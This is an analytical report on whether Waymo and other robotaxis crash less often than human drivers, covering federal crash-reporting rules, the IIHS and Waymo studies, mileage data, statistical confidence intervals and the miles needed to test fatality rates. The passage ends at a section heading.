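Before June 16, 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. They had one day to report the more serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide. Four cases show how the rules compare with what a driver in California, where the reporting threshold is $1,000, would have to do:

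| What happens | Company, before June 2025 | Company, since June 2025 | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger goes to hospital | Report within one day | Report within five days | Police report |
| Another car bumps the stopped car, $500 damage | Report | No report | No report |
| The car scrapes a parked van, $500 damage | Report | Monthly report | No report |
| Another car hits it, $3,000 damage | Report | Monthly report | Police report, which many drivers never make |

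Reports per mile would have fallen in June 2025 even if the cars had driven exactly as before. The self-driving car also did the hitting in a larger share of the minor crashes reported since then, because companies no longer have to report most small bumps from other drivers. Crashes with an airbag deployment or a hospital visit are better for studying trends across that date, because companies had to report them under both versions of the rule.

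The new threshold still does not match the one for human-driven cars. A light knock that would only scratch a private car can break an exposed sensor costing more than $1,000 on a self-driving car. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it was unclear whether the new data are comparable to police-reported crashes.

NHTSA has since decided to keep the order as it is. After receiving fourteen public comments, it rejected proposals to change the definitions, collect mileage or add independent verification (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, May 2026). It expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of self-driving vehicles a year. The current version of the order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into permanent regulations.

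### From 1,692 records to 159 crashes

Teoh and colleagues worked with the older and broader rules, using federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced the file in four steps:

| Step | Left in the file | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start with every record | 1,692 | |
| Keep one record per incident | 977 | 715 |
| Keep real crashes on public roads with the automation on | 738 | 239 |
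| Drop incidents with too little description to judge | 736 | 2 |
| Keep crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 | 577 |

The 239 excluded incidents include 88 that happened off public roads, such as in parking garages, 76 that were not crashes, and 107 in which a person was driving. Some incidents belong to more than one group. The researchers did not count running over small debris or being struck by the arm of a parking gate as a crash. They did count crashes in which a test driver took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. Excluding these would have left out software failures whenever a person tried to correct them.

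The last step removed the most incidents and required the most judgment. The three researchers rated each crash "yes," "maybe" or "no" from its written account, and when no two of them agreed, they settled the rating by discussion. They always rated a crash "yes" if an airbag deployed. They considered the type of impact, the damage and any injuries rather than relying on repair costs or towing alone, because exposed sensors make both misleading.

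The researchers rated 80 of the 159 crashes "yes" and 79 "maybe." Including the "maybe" cases nearly doubles the count, which makes the self-driving cars look worse. But the researchers also lowered the count, in the cars' favor, by assuming that a crash would probably not have led to a police report if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. They rated 34 of the 75 crashes in which the company recorded a minor, moderate or serious injury as not reportable. Waymo avoids this judgment in its own comparison by counting every alleged injury and raising the human figure to allow for unreported crashes.

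To test their ratings, the researchers checked the federal records for mentions of police involvement, such as an investigation or information from a police report. They found such mentions for 16 percent of the crashes rated "no," 42 percent of those rated "maybe" and 68 percent of those rated "yes." The ratings therefore separate minor crashes from serious ones fairly well.

The check suggests that 159 crashes is roughly the right count, although some individual crashes are probably misclassified. Police were involved in about 87 of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept and in 16 percent of the 577 they rejected, or about 92, for a total of about 180. Teoh and colleagues also take the check as a sign that their count may be too high, because police were involved in so few of the crashes they kept, but this leaves out the 92 they rejected. The check is not conclusive, since an officer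 may attend a crash without filing a report.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang repeated the exercise with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which applied written criteria to each account. On a sample restricted in the same way, the model rated 26.8 percent of crashes as "yes" or "maybe," compared with the researchers' 21.6 percent. Part of the gap is probably because the criteria made a crash reportable if there was any complaint of pain. The model's rating also changed in about 18 percent of cases when Jang added or removed details that should not have mattered, such as the operator's name.

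Whether Waymo looks safer than human drivers depends on the last cleaning step. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers kept 64 of those. Average human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Waymo therefore seems to crash less than a third as often as people, but would seem to crash nearly twice as often without that step. For Waymo to match human drivers, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they removed. Differences in judgment as large as those between the researchers and Jang's model would affect far fewer crashes.

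### Traps in the federal files

*Duplicate filings* made up 42 percent of the original records. Companies sent updates as separate reports, and two companies often reported the same crash. General Motors filed alongside Cruise, which it owned, and Waymo filed alongside Transdev, the contractor that supplied its test drivers. NHTSA's files include an incident number meant to link such reports. Teoh and colleagues say that it works only within one company's reports, but Jang found that it linked 149 pairs or groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and Transdev. After using it, Jang found only five more duplicate pairs among 2,668 incidents. NHTSA warns that the number can be missing or wrong when a report lacks details such as the vehicle's identification number, so the links still need checking. Since June 2025, only one company generally has to report each crash.

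Companies record driverless operation differently on the federal form, which has a field for the type of driver or operator. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, but Cruise entered a remote operator. In the 2021–2024 data, Jang found 456 crashes marked "none", of which 455 were Waymo's, so a study that used this filter to describe driverless cars in general would effectively describe one company. Adding the remote category raises the total to 576, including 121 crashes from other companies, but a person may have been steering some of the cars in that category from a distance. The form does not distinguish remote steering from remote assistance, in which a person only answers queries from the car.

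Tow-away counts reflect fleet practice more than damage. In Jang's full set of 2,450 incidents, which runs into 2026, tow trucks removed only the reporting company's vehicle in 791 crashes and removed the other party's vehicle in 159. The gap comes from companies towing cars that a person could have driven home. If damage explained the towing, the other party's vehicle should be towed more often, because the self-driving car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it.

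If a serious crash means one with an airbag deployment, a clear injury or any tow, 43 percent of the incidents qualify. If only a tow of the other party's vehicle counts, the share falls to 16 percent. IIHS has asked NHTSA to mark which crashes fall under the rules for more serious cases, since these come closer to what police record. That would help, but the marked crashes would still include every one in which a self-driving car was towed because of a broken sensor.

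The company whose car crashed supplies the *narrative*. Teoh and colleagues report that companies had redacted nearly all the narratives, some of them completely. Companies may claim confidentiality for the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release and that it will keep reviewing the redactions.

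Even a complete narrative can mislead. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded on the form showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Jang's model, working from the narratives, identified only 7 of them, even though it was instructed to consider the contact and ignore fault. The narratives also left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. The model rated 18 percent of crashes with an airbag deployment "not reportable" because the text never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking the airbag entry separately.

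*Parked cars and crashes without contact* appear in the federal files but not in the human crash figures used for comparison. A Waymo waiting at the curb may have its software running, so a driver who clips it can produce a federal report. Police databases treat a parked car as an object, not a crashed vehicle. Waymo therefore leaves out crashes without contact and those in which its car was in a valid parking space. It publishes the federal report numbers of the crashes it includes, so anyone can look up the ones it left out and decide whether the exclusions were fair.

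Some crashes are also missing from the data. Operators of self-driving fleets monitor their own cars through many sensors and can hardly miss a serious crash. Carmakers may know much less about private cars with driver assistance. Consumer Reports describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Federal counts of Level 2 crashes are therefore incomplete, and a carmaker with better data connections to its cars may appear to have more crashes because it learns about more of them.

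A company can also know about a crash and not report it fully. In 2024, NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise over its incomplete reporting of a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### The missing miles

Crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely a system is used, and how often each use does harm. For example, Teoh and colleagues counted 16 driverless Waymo crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but Waymo's driverless miles rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so its crash rate fell by about a third.

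Waymo reports the following driverless miles through June 2026:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 |
| Total | 271.3 |

Other companies publish little or no mileage, and NHTSA does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 50 involved Cruise's cars and 10 involved those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. If Zoox's cars had driven 2 million miles, their rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than average human drivers. If they had driven 10 million miles, the rate would be 1 per million, far better. Even for Waymo, no rate can be calculated for the 25 crashes that its cars had with a test driver on board, because the company publishes only its driverless miles.

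Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage data and can include every company. But a fleet with a reassuring mix can still crash too often.

Waymo counts its own miles and publishes the figures, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but not its odometer readings. NHTSA can demand mileage figures when it investigates a company, but it does not routinely collect or check them.

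Waymo's cars had 64 police-reported crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles the company reported for 2021 to 2024. Average human drivers would have had that many in about 16 million miles. Waymo would therefore have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold for its true crash rate to be as high as the human one. For a company with a smaller advantage over human drivers, a modest mileage error could matter much more.

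### What IIHS wants regulators to collect

IIHS's main request to NHTSA is for every company to report its miles each month, by location and in a standard form. Teoh and colleagues would also separate driverless miles from supervised ones, which would make it possible to calculate the missing rates for Zoox and for Waymo's test drivers. Most of the other requests in IIHS's letter address the traps in the crash files:

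- one up-to-date record for each crash;
- no completely redacted narratives, and clear guidance on smaller redactions;
- standard codes for damage, such as a scratched bumper or a broken sensor, in place of phrases like "minor damage";
- the injury scale that police use;
- the level of automation in use immediately before impact, and not just at some point in the previous 30 seconds;
- separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance.

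In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and said that mileage would change the order's focus and burden companies further. The point about purpose is fair, since an investigator can learn from a single strange crash without knowing the fleet's mileage. The point about burden is weaker, since NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours to prepare, and a company that runs a taxi fleet presumably already knows how far its cars have driven.

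Carmakers have shared mileage before. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, studied driver assistance with data pooled from several manufacturers. The mileage came from the cars' data connections and from dealer visits, and the manufacturers recorded it in different ways, but the results agreed with those of earlier studies. IIHS may be able to make its case again when NHTSA proposes permanent regulations, since the agency expects to take public comments.

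## Comparing the two rates on Waymo's record

Only Waymo publishes data on enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's researchers update their comparison every few months. IIHS published an independent one in July 2026, and the insurer Swiss Re earlier counted claims against Waymo.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported Waymo's latest release on September 28. It runs to the end of June 2026 and covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The human benchmark is the location-weighted one for ordinary streets, and Waymo counts every crash whoever was at fault:

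| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The two columns of counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12 percent. Human drivers would therefore have had 841 / 0.8212, or about 1,024, and subtracting 841 gives 183 for Waymo.

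Waymo's reported crash reductions have barely changed as its mileage has grown. In March, at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 92 percent for serious crashes, 83 percent for airbag crashes and 82 percent for injury crashes. In June, at 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94, 82 and 82 percent.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, says companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a good record with old software may not carry over to the new. Waymo replies that it tests every major update before release, and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each part. Waymo's last two data releases help to answer the objection, because subtracting the June totals from the September ones gives the figures for April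 to June 2026. Over those 50 million miles, human drivers would have had about 160 injury crashes and Waymo had about 28, a reduction of 80 to 85 percent allowing for rounding. Human drivers would also have had about 8 serious crashes, while Waymo's total did not rise. If Waymo did not revise its older figures between the two releases, this gives no sign that newer software is worse.

Waymo's publicity goes a little further than its data. In announcing the release, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The 841 is the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers, 1,024, minus the number Waymo had. Each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person, so the wording would be fair if every avoided crash were certain. But the 1,024 includes an estimated 327 crashes that human drivers would not have reported to police. Without that estimate, the difference is about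 514.

In June 2025, Waymo (2025) also narrowed its page to injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries, saying that these measure safety most directly. Rates for police-reported crashes and minor damage are now only in the downloadable files. Waymo's lead over human drivers is smaller on the outcomes it removed. An early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarizes, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported ones. The choice is reasonable because the human benchmark for minor crashes is so uncertain, but someone who reads only the page would get too favorable an idea of Waymo's overall crash record. The IIHS study covers the outcomes that the page leaves out.

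### What three serious crashes can show

The rough rule for confidence intervals fails for a count as small as three crashes. Going two square roots of 3 on either side gives a range from −0.5 to 6.5, but a crash count can't be negative. Waymo instead uses an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate.

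Suppose that a fleet with Waymo's true level of risk would average λ serious crashes over this distance. The probability that it has 3 or fewer is:

e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

If λ were 5, the probability of 3 or fewer crashes would be 27 percent, so a true average of 5 is quite compatible with seeing 3. The probability falls as λ rises, reaching 2.5 percent at λ = 8.8, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The lower end is 0.6, the average at which the probability of 3 or more crashes would be 2.5 percent.

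The interval for Waymo's serious crashes therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8, against 58 for human drivers, so the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. The human figure adds almost no uncertainty because it comes from billions of miles. Waymo tested this with its airbag data and found that once the human data covers more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly changes the interval.

The results are less certain for single cities. Two of the three crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so Waymo can report a 100 percent reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had none. But when no crashes are observed, the exact confidence interval for the expected number runs up to 3.7. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, so a reduction of at least 63 percent is well supported there. In Atlanta they would have had about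 2, so zero crashes is consistent with Waymo being no safer than human drivers.

The count of 3 could also be too low because of how Waymo defines a serious crash. Waymo asks for the police report only if its own federal filing lists the worst injury as serious or fatal, and then counts the crash only if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. A human crash is counted on the police rating alone. If Waymo filed a crash as "moderate" or "unknown" and police recorded an incapacitating injury, the total would omit it. This is a real possibility, because among the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, Waymo had filed 2 as serious, 1 as moderate and 7 as unknown. Waymo also leaves out any case whose police report has not arrived by publication.

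In the benchmark, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes are serious, or about 1 in 18. If Waymo's 183 injury crashes were as severe as human drivers', about 10 would be serious. So the two-step rule could have missed seven serious crashes, more than twice as many as it caught, and the reduction would still be 82 percent. The further reduction from 82 to 95 percent depends on Waymo's injury crashes being milder than human drivers'. That is plausible, but the two-step rule could distort this part of the result.

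A report by Impact NYC on robotaxis in New York, quoted in Miller (2026), found that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller calls the finding wrong, and the crash rates support him. By its own definition, Waymo has had one serious crash per 90 million miles, or one per 31 million at the upper end of the interval. Average drivers in its cities have one per 4.7 million. New York's professional drivers would have to be more than six times as safe as those average drivers to have a lower rate than even Waymo's upper limit. More likely, the report defined a serious crash differently for the two fleets.

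### The Institute's independent study

Teoh and colleagues compared the 50 million driverless miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas, again leaving out freeways. After filtering out crashes that nobody would normally report to police, they found:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction, with 95% confidence interval |
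|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, any severity | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68 to 89) |

The first row depends on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable person would report. They rated 25 of the row's 64 Waymo crashes "yes" and the other 39 "maybe." Counting only the "yes" crashes would give 0.50 per million miles and a reduction of 88 percent, so the published 68 percent is the less favorable figure for Waymo. Some filter is clearly necessary, because Waymo estimates from its sensors that in 41 percent of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

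The injury row is based on only 14 crashes and leaves out the 7 whose severity Waymo had filed as unknown. If all 7 had injured someone, the rate would be 0.42 and the reduction 72 percent.

The researchers also did not adjust the pooled human rate for the mix of cities. The Los Angeles area accounted for 41 percent of the human miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's, while 56 percent of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Weighting the four cities' human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the human figure from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68 to 67 percent. For injuries, the reduction falls from 81 to 79 percent. The mix of cities hardly affects this study's results, unlike those of Waymo's study.

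David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." IIHS paid for the study, and its judgments are independent, but it relies on Waymo's own accounts of mileage and crashes.

### Why the totals agree and the cities do not

The two studies put the overall reduction in injury crashes at 82 and 81 percent. By city, they look like this:

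| City | Waymo's study: Waymo / human | Reduction | IIHS study: Waymo / human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% | 0 / 1.42 | Too few miles |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% | Not covered | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% |

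Both of Waymo's overall rates are roughly two and a half times the Institute's. The human rate is higher because Waymo's researchers add unreported crashes and give more weight to dangerous neighborhoods. The rate for the cars is higher because they count every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues dropped crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left. Because both rates rise by about the same factor, the percentage reduction is nearly the same, at 81 and 82 percent. The two increases have different causes, so this agreement is partly luck, but both methods would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the true reduction to be near zero.

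In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human benchmarks differ by factors of 1.47 and 1.44. Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes is a factor of 1.47, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without that correction, the two teams' separate estimates of the human rate from state crash records are almost the same in those cities.

San Francisco is where they part. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles and the Institute's is 1.27, a factor of more than five. Setting Waymo's own rate of 0.67 against each version of the benchmark shows what each choice contributes:

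| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction against Waymo's 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police records (IIHS) | 1.27 | 47% |
| City only, police records | 3.98 | 83% |
| City, with unreported crashes added | 5.82 | 88% |
| City, weighted by where Waymo drives | 6.71 | 90% |

The choice of area matters far more than the other two. Teoh and colleagues used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, because federal mileage data are available for it. Waymo's cars were then driving roughly within San Francisco County, whose streets are much denser. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison, since people drive throughout it. The city figure is a better benchmark for how the cars did on the streets they used. The mismatch also explains why the Institute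 found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, against 76 percent in Phoenix.

Some of the gap may come from the data. California's crash records often lack coordinates, so the researchers matched places by name. The official mileage for the San Francisco area also jumped from 8.2 billion in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect is an error or a change in state reporting. If the mileage had stayed at the 2023 level, the human crash rate would be higher and the 35 percent would become about 41 percent. Phoenix's official mileage dropped instead, and the same adjustment there would lower the 76 percent to about 75.

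Waymo's San Francisco benchmark has also changed. It was 7.91 in an earlier release, 18 percent higher than it is now. The fall may reflect the company's expansion into quieter parts of the Bay Area, which the weighting is designed to account for. Modest errors in the benchmark have little effect on a reduction this large. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below the current benchmark and would be 92 percent below the earlier one.

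More drastic changes do move the overall figure. The next table keeps Waymo's 183 injury crashes and varies only the human side:

| Human benchmark, all cities | Expected injury crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 697 | 74% |
| Wider-area rate for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes | 625 | 71% |
| The Institute's human rate everywhere | 404 | 55% |

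The comparison in the last row is deliberately unfair to Waymo. It counts every Waymo crash with an alleged injury, however slight, but only the human crashes that police recorded, averaged over entire urban areas. Waymo still has fewer than half as many. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes in Waymo's own method, but even without that city, Waymo has 127 injury crashes against an expected 471, a reduction of 73 percent.

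Waymo's injury rate also varies much less across the five cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, than the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. The software may handle well what makes dense streets dangerous for people, the benchmarks may overstate that danger, or both. The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles are the most trustworthy because two independent benchmarks agree there. Waymo's own method gives its lowest reductions in those two cities, 71 and 65 percent.

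### Insurance claims

Swiss Re's study used liability claims instead of police records. It compared claims that other people made against Waymo for damage or injury over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers insured in the same ZIP codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo, reductions of 88 and 92 percent compared with the human drivers. An earlier version of the study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

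With this method, nobody has to guess what a reasonable driver would report, and the cost of Waymo's sensors doesn't affect the results, because liability claims cover only other people's losses. But these claims depend on blame. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo will not usually have a claim against the company, so the study measures mostly the crashes for which other people hold Waymo responsible. It cannot confirm the Institute's figure for crashes in general.

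The Swiss Re study is also small. Two injury claims against roughly 25 expected give an exact interval from 0.2 to 7.2 claims, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 71 to 99 percent. Swiss Re does not seem to have updated it, since Waymo's current page and the 2026 pricing paper both still cite the 25.3-million-mile version, which covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven. The study is useful as a check by a different method on a fleet that was then much smaller.

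### Cars with nobody aboard

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data for the third quarter of 2026 cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An ordinary taxi carries a driver even between fares, and Koopman told Zipper that he would expect this difference alone to mean robotaxis do only a third as much harm to occupants.

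The crash records support the direction of his claim. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Institute's study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those (81 percent) damaged only property. Someone was riding in the car in the other 33 crashes, and 18 of those (55 percent) damaged only property.

Doyeon Jang measured the effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using 167 driverless crashes from all operators:

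| Group | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 65.6% |
| Self-driving cars, occupied | 43.8% |
| Self-driving cars, all | 28.1% |
| Self-driving cars, empty | 13.8% |

The gap between human drivers and all self-driving cars is 37.5 percentage points. It shrinks to 21.8 points when only occupied self-driving cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Jang adds that excluding empty cars creates another problem, because a car with a passenger may be on different streets at different hours from one returning to its depot.

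Jang's 42 percent describes how often a crash hurts someone once it has happened. Waymo's 82 percent also reflects how rarely Waymo crashes, so it can't simply be cut by 42 percent. If every Waymo had been occupied and had injured people as often as the occupied ones did, there would have been 1.4 times as many injury crashes by the Institute's numbers, or 1.6 times as many by Jang's. Waymo's 183 would become roughly 250 to 290, against the same 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 72 to 75 percent.

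Airbag crashes, which do not depend on anyone being aboard, also fell by 82 percent. If empty seats explained most of the injury reduction, the airbag reduction should have been much smaller.

Empty seats bias the comparison when the question is how well the software drives. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people exposed to injury can reasonably count as a benefit, unless the cars add to traffic. Empty miles do add to traffic. If half the miles are empty, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it carries someone, 64 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, since human taxis also drive around empty.

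At 18 percent of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced to raise total crashes. Waymo understates its own case on its page, where it puts the required increase in miles driven at more than 80 percent.

### Night driving and slow streets

Neither Waymo nor the Institute could compare Waymo's cars with people driving at the same hours. In the Institute's data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more at night, or its cars may do relatively worse then, but nobody can tell which without mileage by hour. If Waymo does drive more at night, the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

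Speed may bias the comparison in the other direction. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and said the comparison with human driving was not "apples to apples." In the Institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with 20 percent of human crashes.

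Leaving out freeways addresses the most obvious part of Liu's objection, and weighting by location addresses some of the rest. But the weighting is by small area rather than by street, so a Waymo on a quiet side street and a commuter on the six-lane road beside it fall in the same cell. If Waymos choose slower streets than people do within each cell, part of the reduction in crashes comes from the route. Passengers on the slower route still avoid those crashes, so the mismatch matters more to anyone who wants to know how the software would do on the faster road.

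### Who did the counting

Much of the research on Waymo's safety comes from its own employees. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, pointing to the crash and location files it publishes.

Both are partly right. Waymo releases enough data for outsiders to repeat its calculations, and outsiders have used the records. A reporter at Understanding AI read the accounts of 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and the Institute based a study on the federal file six months after Liu spoke. Outsiders still lack the video, the sensor logs and an independent count of the miles driven. Liu also wanted controlled experiments that vary the weather and the road, which crash counts cannot replace.

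Carol Flannagan, who led the ride-hail study that Cruise used as its benchmark and works at the same university as Liu, takes a more favorable view. She said in Waymo's June announcement that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons and that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Waymo chose the quotation, but the city table supports her point about consistency for injuries in four of the five cities, even with the Institute's lower human rates, which do not cover Atlanta.

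### Missy Cummings and the remote staff

Waymo's cars can call on remote human helpers, some of them in the Philippines, whose role none of the crash rates measure. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, argues that the company cannot claim its car is safe without describing "the nature of human babysitting." According to Zipper, she also argues that these helpers could be affecting the safety estimates and may have contributed to the stoppages of December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights and many Waymos froze at intersections.

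Waymo answers that remote staff only supply information when a car requests it in an unusual situation. It also says that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited the program and found that it follows industry best practices. The journalist Junko Yoshida replied that basic facts are still missing, including how many cars each remote worker handles, how the company hires these workers and how long the signal takes to reach the car.

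The audit does not settle the dispute, because following good practice does not show how many crashes the remote staff prevent. The comparison still holds, since the 82 percent figure describes the service as it runs, including remote staff, just as a human driver's record includes any help from passengers. Cummings's objection concerns how much of the result is due to the software. If remote workers regularly keep the cars out of trouble, the software is less capable than the crash rate suggests, and the rate could worsen if Waymo spread the same number of workers over a much larger fleet. So far the injury figure has stayed at 82 percent while total mileage grew from 170 million to 271 million, but without staffing numbers nobody outside the company can say whether remote help grew in proportion.

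## Testing the claim for deaths

Waymo's result for serious injuries is based on 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. Human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities are involved in fatal crashes about 22 times per billion miles, roughly a tenth of their rate for serious injury or worse. A fleet therefore has to drive about ten times as far to provide equally strong evidence about deaths.

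### How many miles the test needs

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, and its true risk per mile is *F*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − F)^n, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). A tester who wants 95 percent confidence asks how many miles would bring that chance down to 5 percent if the fleet were only as safe as people. Solving e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives:

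n = −ln(0.05) / F, or about 3 / F

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, used the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. They concluded that developers would need other ways of showing safety, and that regulations would have to adapt.

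The same formula shows how much easier the test is for other outcomes. The human rates for the first three rows are Waymo's benchmarks, and the last comes from the Institute's study:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
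| Death | 0.022 | 136 million |

A clean record over these distances shows only that the fleet is probably better than people, perhaps by very little. Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. Over 5 billion miles, people would have 54.5 deaths at the 2016 rate, and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would have 43.6. Chance typically moves a count of 43.6 by its square root, 6.6, and the gap of 10.9 is 1.645 times that, which is the margin a one-sided 95 percent test requires. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for this case. Even over that distance, the fleet would pass only about half the time, because its count would exceed 43.6 by chance in the other half.

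### Deaths, fatal crashes or vehicles

Kalra and Paddock divided deaths by miles. Driverless Future, a website about automated driving, objected that they should have counted fatal crashes instead, because one crash can kill several people. Using 32,166 fatal crashes, it calculated that the test would need 291 million miles for 95 percent confidence and 67 million for 50 percent.

That correction is sound but incomplete, because the human rate has to count vehicles, as it does for minor collisions. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion comparable miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used. This halves the distance needed, to 136 million miles. Part of the difference in rates comes from counting vehicles, and the rest comes from the roads, since the Institute's figure covers four urban areas without their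 freeways.

A fatal crash does not end the test, but it does lengthen it. *Automated Driving System Safety* proposes a method for any count from zero to ten fatal crashes, based on the upper confidence limit of the fleet's rate. It criticizes earlier models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low counts. The objection hardly matters at 44 deaths but matters a great deal at two. With exact Poisson limits and the Institute's human rate, the distances are:

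| Fatal crashes so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |
| 4 | 9.2 | 415 million |

### The fatal crashes involving a Waymo

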